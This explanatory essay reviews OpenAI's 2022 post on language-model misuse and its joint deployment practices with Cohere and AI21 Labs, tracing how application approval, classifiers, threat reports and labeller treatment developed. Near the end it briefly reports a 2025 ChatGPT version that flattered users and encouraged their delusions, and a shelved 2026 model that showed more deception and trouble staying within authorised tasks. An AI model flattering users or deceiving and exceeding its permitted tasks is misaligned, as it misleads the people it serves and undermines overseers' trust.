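# OpenAI's 2022 lessons on language model misuse and the joint deployment practices with Cohere and AI21 Labs

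## What were the two documents, and why did they appear in 2022?

In 2022 OpenAI, the American company that develops the GPT language models, published two short documents on how to offer access to such models without helping people do harm with them. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (the March post), dated 3 March, is an essay by eight employees on what the company had learned about safety and abuse from two years of running a commercial service. *Best practices for deploying language models* (the joint statement), dated 2 June, is a one-page list of practices that OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended to any organisation that develops or deploys large language models. It includes supporting quotations from five other organisations.

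Neither document was binding, and there was no common standard for them to build on. A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a survey of how developers had released their models since 2018, still found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body responsible for writing one. Each developer made its own rules, and by the spring of 2022 those rules differed widely.

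### Language models, APIs and open release

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict how a text continues. The user supplies an opening, called the prompt, and the model writes a likely continuation. It can do tasks such as translation this way. If the prompt contains three English sentences, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence alone, the most likely continuation is a French translation of the fourth. OpenAI (2020) told its first customers that they could "program" its model by giving it a few examples of the task they wanted done. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the parameters and enough computing power can run the model.

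The same generality makes misuse hard to foresee. A model that writes product descriptions can also write spam, and it can cause harm without anyone intending it. Slator's trade-press article on the joint statement, *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), quoted a warning from Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of the AI developer Anthropic that these models can produce racist and sexist text and plausible but false statements.

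How much a developer can do about any of this depends on how it gives access to its model. With an API (application programming interface), the model's parameters stay on the provider's computers, and a customer's software sends text to the model over the internet and receives its output. Since every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can decide who gets an account, limit how much text each account generates, screen inputs and outputs, and cut off customers who break the rules.

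In an open release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and other people run the model on their own machines. Misuse is then hard to track, as Solaiman noted, and users can weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. The developer also cannot take the model back. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps, first on hosted servers and later by publishing the parameters, but the parameters leaked after twelve days.

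An API gives a company real but incomplete control over how its model is used, and that control has downsides. Customers can share their passwords, and some attacks require only the ability to query the model. Outside researchers can also query the model but see little of how it works, and a few rich companies keep making the critical decisions. Solaiman acknowledged that downloadable models are harder to police, which carries some weight because Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that favors open release.

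### From GPT-2 to the API

Before offering its models through an API, OpenAI experimented with open release. In 2019 it published GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, in stages because it feared that people would use the model for disinformation, among other things. It released three smaller versions first: one with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, and one with 774 million in August. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied the risks. In August, OpenAI reported work by Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

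With that last release, OpenAI described the whole exercise as a test case for developers of later models. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat and that a determined group could build such a model without its help. By August it had already spoken with more than five groups that had done so. It's hard to say what the test established, because nine months without strong evidence of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth abusing. The November release could not be undone, so anyone who later found a harmful use for the model could pursue it.

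With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI kept the parameters to itself and sold access. The API opened on 11 June 2020 as a private beta for selected customers. *OpenAI Releases General-Purpose API* (Comeau, 2020) called it the company's first commercial product. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release: sales would help pay for its research, including safety and policy work; few firms could run such large models themselves; and OpenAI could respond to misuse, because it could widen or narrow access as it learned, which it could not do with a published model. Only the last reason is about safety. A company that wanted revenue from GPT-3 had good reason to build an API whatever it thought about disinformation, so the choice alone is weak evidence of caution.

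The procedures around the API are better evidence. OpenAI had to review each customer's product before it could go live, a step called application approval. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and how its maker planned to handle misuse. They worried most about products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Having a person check the output, or capping its length, counted in an application's favour. OpenAI also said it would cut off customers for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

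The private phase ended on 18 November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waitlist and let developers in supported countries sign up immediately. OpenAI (2021) said progress on safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. Tens of thousands of developers were using the service by then. OpenAI still required approval for applications, and it published a list of forbidden content that included hate speech, malware and political campaigning. It banned adult material because its systems could not yet reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material.

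By the start of 2022, OpenAI had a year and a half of experience with commercial use of its language models and had just greatly expanded access to them.

### The authors and the three companies

Eight people at OpenAI wrote the March post: Miles Brundage, Katie Mayer, Tyna Eloundou, Sandhini Agarwal, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Jan Leike and Pamela Mishkin. Brundage led the company's policy research, and Leike led its research on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. Most of the others worked on policy or product safety. Their job was to worry about the API, so they knew it well, but they were also evaluating their own work.

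Cohere and AI21 Labs sold the same kind of service. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, who had all studied computer science at the University of Toronto, founded Cohere in that city in 2019 to sell language models to businesses. Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen started AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, in 2017. It played a small part in the GPT-2 episode in 2019 when, as OpenAI recorded at the time, it built its own text generator and released only a version with 345 million parameters, pointing out that this matched the public version of GPT-2 in size. By late 2026, Cohere was raising up to C$7bn at a valuation of C$35.7bn, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, while AI21 Labs had cut 110 of its 180 jobs and stopped selling language models, according to Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*.

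### The quarrel over release in spring 2022

On 17 May 2022, between the March post and the joint statement, four Stanford academics, including Liang and Bommasani, published a proposal titled *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. It opens by comparing how organisations released their models. It lists three groups as open: EleutherAI, a volunteer collective; Meta, the owner of Facebook, which had just released a large model; and BigScience, an international research project led by Hugging Face. OpenAI favoured staged release and gave the general public API access only. Microsoft also ran an API, but for a restricted set of academics. Google and its sister company DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher.

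Solaiman plotted language models by date, size and manner of release, and found that limits on access became more common after GPT-2. Models under six billion parameters still tended to be open, while developers, especially large companies, tended to restrict access to more powerful ones. This pattern could equally reflect the view that stronger models need more care or the developers' commercial interests.

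Liang and colleagues did not say which developers were right, but they objected to each one deciding alone how to release its models. First, a single developer can put everybody at risk. If nine companies hold back a dangerous model and a tenth publishes it, the restraint of the nine achieves little. (They granted that the models of 2022 might be safe enough to release fairly openly, but capabilities were advancing too fast to assume the same of later ones.) Second, nobody knew how severe the risks were, so developers who kept their experience to themselves would each have to discover the same harms again, and the public would suffer them each time. Commercial pressure made this worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may fall behind one that doesn't.

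Liang and colleagues proposed a review board for foundation models, their term for large models that others can adapt to many uses. A model's developer would post a call describing which models are available and what research it would most like to see. A researcher who wanted to test, for example, whether a model repeats private information from its training text would answer with a two- or three-page proposal stating the goal, the kind of access needed, and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal and recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would then make the final decision and, if it agreed, provide the access. Liang and colleagues expected norms to develop from many such decisions, as in case law, because people find it easier to judge one request than to agree on a principle.

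They wanted the board to include members from universities, industry and civil society. They argued that the public would not trust a board controlled by developers, and that a board without developers might get nothing done. The obvious weakness is that a developer could ignore the board whenever it liked, and the only consequence would be that everyone could see it had done so. The scheme would also have little influence over groups such as EleutherAI, because nobody needs permission to study a model they can download.

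The Stanford proposal concerned access for outside researchers. Liang and colleagues expressly left out the deployment of models to users in products, which was the whole business of OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs. The joint statement, which came sixteen days later, dealt with such deployment.

The joint statement came out sixteen days after the Stanford proposal, but it probably didn't begin as a response to it. That is a short time for three competitors to agree on a text, and OpenAI had already written in March, more than two months before the proposal, that it was "actively discussing many of these issues with other companies deploying language models", though it didn't name them. The people involved did know each other's work. The Stanford proposal thanks Brundage, among others, for comments, and OpenAI's March post thanks Liang and Bommasani. Liang also referred readers to the Stanford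 proposal in a quotation printed with the joint statement.

OpenAI gave a purpose for each document but didn't explain the timing. The March post was meant to help other developers deal with misuse, and the joint statement was meant to give other providers practices to adopt. Judging from the sequence of events, the documents most likely appeared in 2022 because OpenAI had two years of experience to report and had just opened access to the general public, while other companies were now selling language models or giving them away.

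### The limits the documents set themselves

Both documents are explicitly based on experience with APIs. OpenAI wrote in footnotes to the March post that its lessons were most relevant to others who deploy models through an API, though it expected some to be useful to companies building their own products or considering open release. It added that it was explaining its approach without suggesting that everyone should adopt it, and that different developers taking different paths could be valuable.

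The joint statement is bolder because it offers advice to the whole industry, whereas OpenAI's account three months earlier described one company's method. Both rest on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI and its two partners called the practices "preliminary" and expected them to change significantly as commercial uses developed. But they also presented them as applicable to any organization developing or deploying large language models, and hoped they would be useful "regardless of release strategy", including open release.

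Some of that advice also applies to a group that publishes its model's parameters. The group can still test the model before release, document its known faults and say what people may not do with it. But it cannot limit how many requests other people make or approve their products before launch, which are two of the enforcement methods the three companies recommended.

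## What did OpenAI say it had learned, and has it held up?

The March post begins with OpenAI's approach to releasing models, known as iterative deployment. Because nobody understood well what language models could do or how people would abuse them, OpenAI released its models in steps and made corrections along the way. It named five strategies. Before a release, staff analysed the risks with safety tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They gave access to a small group first, as with the private betas of GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. They piloted unfamiliar uses with a few customers. Once a product was running, they reviewed what customers did with it and limited how much text each could generate and how fast. After a safety incident or a major launch, they reviewed what had happened.

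OpenAI also admitted some failures. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, not a product, and so had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy. It was also still looking for safety requirements that reduced risk without burdening developers too much. The filtering is probably the most serious of these problems, because a company can rewrite a policy quickly but has to train a model again to remove what it learned from toxic text. OpenAI believed that its approach had still reduced harm compared with a hands-off one, but it gave no figures.

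### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI designed its rules and detection systems around the misuses it expected, which were misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious code from Codex, its programming model. By March 2022 it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who wanted to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. It didn't break the number down by type or year.

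The count covers only the people OpenAI caught. A competent influence operation looks like ordinary political opinion, so it is harder to spot than medical spam, which comes in bulk and is easy to recognise. OpenAI also banned political campaigning and reviewed applications before launch, which may have kept some propagandists out. Propaganda may therefore be rare among its cases because few people tried it, because these measures worked, or because the propagandists avoided detection.

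The March post says little about erotic content, a large category of misuse, mentioning only that OpenAI's classifiers detect it and existing tests miss it. Steven Adler, who co-wrote the post, described the problem in an October 2025 essay for the *New York Times*, reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next as *Moral hazard*. In the spring of 2021, when Adler led product safety at OpenAI, the team discovered that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game was producing sexual fantasies, some of them involving children or violent abduction. Either the player or the model might introduce this content. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as sexually explicit. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses, partly because it lacked the tools to manage them safely.

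OpenAI's own data suggest that this was not limited to one game. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that people labelled 1.49% of random samples of the company's traffic as sexual content, compared with 0.55% as harassment, 0.48% as violence and 0.17% as hateful content.

Five years after the role-playing game, OpenAI still couldn't reliably separate the sexual content it would accept from the content it wouldn't. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would allow erotica for verified adults. It dropped the plan the following March amid worries from investors and its own staff, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) repeated a *Financial Times* report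 that, in testing, OpenAI had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest.

### Long articles and short posts

OpenAI also changed its mind about long texts. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations, and OpenAI feared that they would use GPT-3 to mass-produce them, so it capped the length of the model's outputs. It then piloted long-form generation with a small number of customers and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that the greater risk might be short posts that amplify misleading content or make it look popular.

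The pilot is decent evidence against the caps but weak evidence about propaganda. OpenAI published no numbers from it, and the few customers involved had agreed to work with the company, so they were unlikely to be running influence operations. Their fairly harmless use of long text also doesn't show that short text is dangerous when other people use it.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) made the argument more fully in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. Their report, a joint project of OpenAI and researchers at Stanford and Georgetown, drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They took both kinds of text seriously. Short posts create the impression that many people hold an opinion. Operators of fake accounts used to give themselves away by pasting the same words repeatedly. With a model, they can phrase one message in many different ways, so a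 small group can look like a large one.

Long articles serve a different purpose, which is to get a claim republished by outlets that readers trust. They take a lot of work to fake by hand. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, was exposed after an editor noticed that its invented journalists had plagiarised one another. A model that writes an original article in seconds makes such plagiarism unnecessary.

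Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a model saves a propagandist money. Suppose a worker earns w per hour and in that hour can write h posts or review r machine-written ones. Generating a post costs c, and a share p of the generated posts are usable. If people write everything, n posts cost nw/h. With a model, the operator has to generate and review n/p posts to get n usable ones, which costs (n/p)(c + w/r). When c is close to zero, the model is cheaper if

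r/h > 1/p.

If one post in five is usable, the model saves time as long as a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. That is easy with tweets. It was harder with articles in 2022, because models often repeated themselves or lost coherence in long documents, so a smaller share of their output was usable. OpenAI's new emphasis on short posts therefore suited the models available at the time, but there was little reason to expect it to remain right as models improved.

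### What the threat reports show

The reports OpenAI has published since 2024 on the abuse of its models bear out the claim that misuse goes well beyond propaganda. The February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. People using ChatGPT then took over on Telegram and pressed the men for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, though its main evidence was what the scammers had typed. Another group posed as law firms that recover money for scam victims.

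Short posts appear in the reports as well. Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write batches of comments that other accounts then posted. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account mattered more than the use of AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that a China-linked group generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

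But long-form operations continued. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign built around a supposed institute in Israel, whose website was full of copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the campaign seemed to have reached only small audiences. Two months later the company banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, much like the Syrian front of a decade earlier.

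In the same October report, OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and that much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any it had disrupted before. Limiting output length or focusing on short posts would have done little about any of this.

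Like the 2022 count, these reports are limited because OpenAI sees only what happens on its own service. In the February 2026 report, for example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

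In March 2022 OpenAI also wrote that it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year", which is weaker than a promise. The percentages that Markov and colleagues published that August are some help, but they measure how common certain kinds of text were, not the number of incidents. The later threat reports are largely case studies, which can describe in detail how a romance scam works without showing how many such scams OpenAI stopped or whether the number is rising. In October 2025 the company did publish figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT users. Adler called this a small step and objected that, without earlier figures, nobody could tell whether things had improved.

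### Tests that missed the real risks

OpenAI had used academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing models, and found that they often missed the dangers it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, and others lumped every harm together as "toxicity". Many didn't account for who was using the text and for what. Some were multiple choice, although much of the risk lies in what a model writes freely, and their prompts didn't resemble customers' prompts. They also didn't test whether a model follows a safety instruction, such as keeping violence out of a story, and they left out kinds of output, including erotica, that OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse.

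There is good evidence for the complaint that other people's tests are unrealistic, although a company that scores badly on them has an obvious motive for making it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort prompts from OpenAI's API by purpose. Of these prompts, 45.6% were requests for free text generation, and only 3.5% were for classification, the kind of task that a benchmark can easily score.

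Better evidence came from the content classifiers OpenAI had been building. Markov and colleagues, three of whom had also written the March post, trained a model to score text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It gave separate scores for three severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The main difficulty was that text in these categories was rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, or about one in every 2,500.

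To get around this, the researchers used active learning, a method that uses the classifier's scores to help choose its training examples. They took a large random sample of real traffic, removed personal information and scored it with the current classifier. They then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classification was least certain. After people labelled these texts, the researchers retrained the classifier on the enlarged set and repeated the process. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. Where they had almost no examples to start from, as with self-harm, they used GPT-3 to generate some.

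The most telling experiment compared classifiers trained on different data. The researchers tested each one on real API traffic and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it caught bad text without flagging innocent text. With about 90,000 public examples, the classifier scored 0.063 on self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. The score for sexual content rose from 0.698 to 0.943 over the same steps. Public data were indeed a poor guide to what people typed into the API, at least in 2022.

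The same point limits how far anyone else can rely on OpenAI's classifier. Markov and colleagues compared it with Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments. OpenAI's classifier did better on text labelled by OpenAI's definitions and on two outside collections of hateful text, but Perspective did better on most categories of its own makers' data. About 95% of the classifier's training examples were in English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested it in other languages. An early version flagged the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. The researchers reduced such errors with made-up sentences that paired the same insults with groups of people and with objects like blankets, but the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

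OpenAI had written in March that it would release new evaluation tools soon, and it did so on 10 August 2022, when it gave API developers free use of the classifiers and published a test dataset (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Privacy and legal concerns kept it from sharing the real traffic, so outsiders can't check the most important results.

Effects on society were even harder to measure. OpenAI had run several internal studies, which it said often "raised more questions than answers". It knew of copywriters who had become far more productive and of some who had lost work, but it did not know the overall effect. It published a research agenda on how Codex might affect jobs and asked outside researchers to help.

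### Safety work that customers wanted

OpenAI's most encouraging lesson was that safety research can make a product better, as it had with InstructGPT. The original GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted to use human feedback to make it better at doing what people asked. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they had the language model answer new prompts and adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

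The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, which was the same size. They did so 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate.

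The safety results were more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers. It did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias. So safety and usefulness went together most clearly where they were nearly the same thing. Customers want a model that stays on task and doesn't invent facts, but few will choose one because it is fairer to other people.

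A model that follows instructions well also follows harmful ones. Goldstein and colleagues cited the InstructGPT work as an example of models becoming easier to use, and warned that propagandists would then need less skill to use them for new tasks.

The March post itself gives examples of safety conflicting with commercial interests. More powerful systems often take longer to test and align, which means giving up immediate profit. Fully automated copywriting might benefit people who sell copy but fill the internet with poor text. OpenAI pledged to keep paying for safety and policy work even where it made its products less commercially valuable, but it didn't specify a budget or a way for outsiders to check that it was doing so.

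OpenAI's later record on that pledge is uneven. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023. But in spring 2025 it released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that encouraged users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adler pointed out that researchers had known of this risk for years and that a test costs less than $10 in computing power. Sycophancy also challenges the idea that safety sells, because users may well enjoy being flattered.

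### Does deployment teach more than research?

OpenAI's underlying claim, which opened the March post, was that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". A year later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave the reasoning: no laboratory can predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so a developer should release it cautiously to a gradually widening group, watch what happens and improve the safeguards. The classifier experiment supports this well. Sycophancy counts against it, because OpenAI learned from the public what it could have found with an inexpensive test before release.

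In April 2025 OpenAI moved further towards learning about misuse after release. It stopped testing new models for their power to persuade or manipulate people and said it would rely on its usage policy and monitoring instead (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). One outside AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn this was reasonable, since persuasion is difficult to measure before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Monitoring, however, detects propaganda only after it has begun to influence people.

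OpenAI had defended iterative deployment a month earlier in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 more cautiously than the model's abilities seemed to warrant. It now expected many small steps, and expected to learn from each one how to make the next system safe. Miles Brundage, whose name comes first on the March post, had left the company by then and publicly objected that this rewrote history. He argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment, and worried that OpenAI was asking for overwhelming proof of danger to justify caution. The events of 2019 support Brundage on GPT-2, since OpenAI studied the risks between releases.

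In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found these problems through internal testing before any customer did, although experience with earlier models may have helped it decide what to test for. Shelving the model is also better evidence that OpenAI is willing to put safety ahead of revenue than anything in the March post. In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

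## What did the joint statement recommend, and did the three companies do it?

The joint statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended seven practices under three headings: prohibit misuse, mitigate unintentional harm, and thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders. Each practice gets only a sentence or two, usually with an example. The companies set no deadlines or numerical targets and didn't appoint anyone to check whether providers followed the advice. An outsider can check some of the practices fairly easily but can hardly check others at all.

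### Rules against misuse

The three companies recommended that providers prohibit misuse, first by publishing rules that forbid harm to people and society, "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing". The rules should also list fields that need extra scrutiny and ban uses that are too risky, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race or religion. Anyone can check whether a provider has published such rules by reading its website.

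OpenAI clearly follows this recommendation. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid spam, fraud, impersonation and political campaigning. They also forbid classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. Customers may not automate high-stakes actions in fields such as housing, credit and medicine without human review. They also may not use OpenAI's outputs to train competing models. OpenAI defends this last rule on safety grounds, because the new model can acquire the old one's abilities without its safeguards, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business.

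The second practice is to build systems that enforce the rules. The companies wrote that these "may include" rate limits, content filtering, application approval before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity. A developer who hits a rate limit or waits for approval knows that the provider uses those methods. Only the provider can see what its monitoring catches, and even the provider doesn't know what goes undetected.

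In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) closer access to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

### The end of application approval

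OpenAI started phasing out application approval less than five months after recommending it as an option. According to *Going live*, a chapter in a Packt programming manual, the earlier rule counted an application as live once it served more than five people, even if they all worked for the developer's company. Developers who went live without approval could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently.

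According to the changelog at the end of its usage policy, OpenAI sorted applications into categories with requirements for each on 7 June 2022, five days after the joint statement. On 25 October it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, as long as they complied with its policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would use automated and manual methods to look for violations.

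Developers had mixed feelings about the October change. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer recalled long delays under the old system and was glad the new one was faster. Another was wary of spending months on a product only to learn after launch that it broke a rule.

The press reported the change much later. Gizmodo (2023) recorded Sam Altman's tweet of 1 March 2023 that "we've also removed our pre-launch review". The same day, TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* described the removal as a new policy. OpenAI was most likely publicising something it had already done, since its changelog has no entry for March 2023 and its spokesperson told TechCrunch that "we've moved" to the new system. OpenAI was also opening the model behind ChatGPT to developers that day, and its president, Greg Brockman,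 told TechCrunch that it wanted to become "super friendly to developers". Some form of review may have survived until March, but OpenAI had ended the compulsory wait in October.

OpenAI gave several reasons. In its November notice, which a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it said that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start. In March the spokesperson added that reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and that OpenAI's monitoring had improved significantly in the past year. TechCrunch also noted a commercial motive. OpenAI was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and an automated system would let it accept more customers.

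The argument for monitoring is fairly good. Reviewers had judged a developer's description of a product, whereas monitoring shows what people do with it. In the role-playing game that troubled OpenAI in 2021, for instance, the problem was the conversations, which a reviewer could easily have failed to predict from an application form. The high approval rate is a less persuasive argument, because some developers may have dropped or changed risky ideas knowing that someone would review them. Without a review, OpenAI also has less chance of stopping a harmful product before anyone uses it.

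Dropping application approval was consistent with the joint statement, which said only that enforcement "may include" it. A provider could follow the practice with just filters and monitoring. Almost any enforcement system would count, so the practice is very easy to satisfy.

### Who still needs approval

OpenAI still requires a few kinds of customer to get approval. Its *Usage policies* (2025), effective that October, required it for national security and intelligence purposes. The November 2026 version adds law enforcement. In *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI described this part of the update as incorporating its existing national security principles.

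OpenAI reviews a request for an exception to its rules by considering the partner's identity, intended use and commitments, and the safeguards that apply. It may require written terms, and any approval covers only that partner and that use. National security and law enforcement customers must preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. They must also obey OpenAI's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight.

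The 2026 policy also requires approval for "model-access intermediaries", meaning services that let other people use OpenAI's models directly. An ordinary application that uses a model to run its own features doesn't need approval. OpenAI doesn't explain the distinction in the policy, but a likely reason is that it has more difficulty identifying users and cutting them off when they go through an intermediary.

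In 2020 OpenAI used approval to screen nearly every product on the API. Today it uses approval to screen customers who have the power of the state behind them or who pass access on to others, and sometimes to permit things that the policy otherwise forbids. Outsiders can read the criteria but can't easily check how OpenAI applies them, because the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing its approvals.

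### Testing models and documenting their faults

The second heading covers unintentional harm, which a model can cause even when nobody is trying to abuse it. The companies recommended that providers test their models comprehensively, reduce sources of bias in the training text, and use techniques such as learning from human feedback to make unsafe behaviour less common. OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short on part of this when it filtered GPT-3's training text.

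An outsider can test a finished model by sending it prompts, but usually can't inspect the training text or learn which tests the provider skipped. "Comprehensive" is also hard to define, as OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy showed in 2025.

Because testing can't remove every fault, the companies also asked providers to document known weaknesses, such as bias and the "ability to produce insecure code" (code that attackers can exploit). They also recommended including safety advice for particular uses, so that a company building a coding assistant, for example, knows to check the model's output for security holes. It's much harder to tell whether a provider has left out a weakness it knows about than to check whether it has published the document.

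### Outside input and the people who label text

Under the third heading, the companies advised providers to build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek broad input, because otherwise models may "reinforce biases or fail to work for some groups". This means hiring people who would notice different problems and consulting groups outside the company. It is probably the hardest of the seven practices to check, because the companies didn't say what counts as diverse, whose input to seek, or what a provider should do when it disagrees with the advice.

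The three companies also recommended that providers publish what they learn about safety and misuse, so that other companies can avoid the same mistakes. OpenAI had just done this in its March post and has continued to do so in its threat reports. Anyone can confirm that such reports exist, but the provider decides which lessons to include.

The last practice is for providers to treat all workers in the supply chain with respect, set high standards for staff who review model outputs, and hold vendors to clear standards. The companies gave the example of "ensuring labelers are able to opt out of a given task". Labellers, who tag the text that classifiers learn from, often work for contractors abroad. Outsiders usually learn about their conditions only if a labeller talks to a reporter or someone leaks documents.

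In January 2023, seven months after the joint statement, *Time* published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. It reported that in late 2021 OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco firm with employees in Kenya, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to help build a tool for detecting toxic text, which later became part of ChatGPT.

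About three dozen people did the work. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail, and all four workers who spoke to Perrigo said the job had scarred them mentally. They had a right to counselling but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52.

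Sama disputed parts of this account. It put hourly pay after tax at $1.46 to $3.74, and said it asked workers to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, not the 150 to 250 that three of them described. It also said individual therapy was available at any time.

OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material, and let them opt out of any work without penalty.

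The case predates the joint statement, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI ignored its own advice. In February 2022, Sama decided to cancel the contracts eight months early, and it delivered its last labels in March. It blamed a separate project in which OpenAI had asked it to collect sexual and violent images, some in illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and called the episode a miscommunication. The workers said their managers had also attributed the cancellation to an earlier *Time* article about Sama's work for Facebook.

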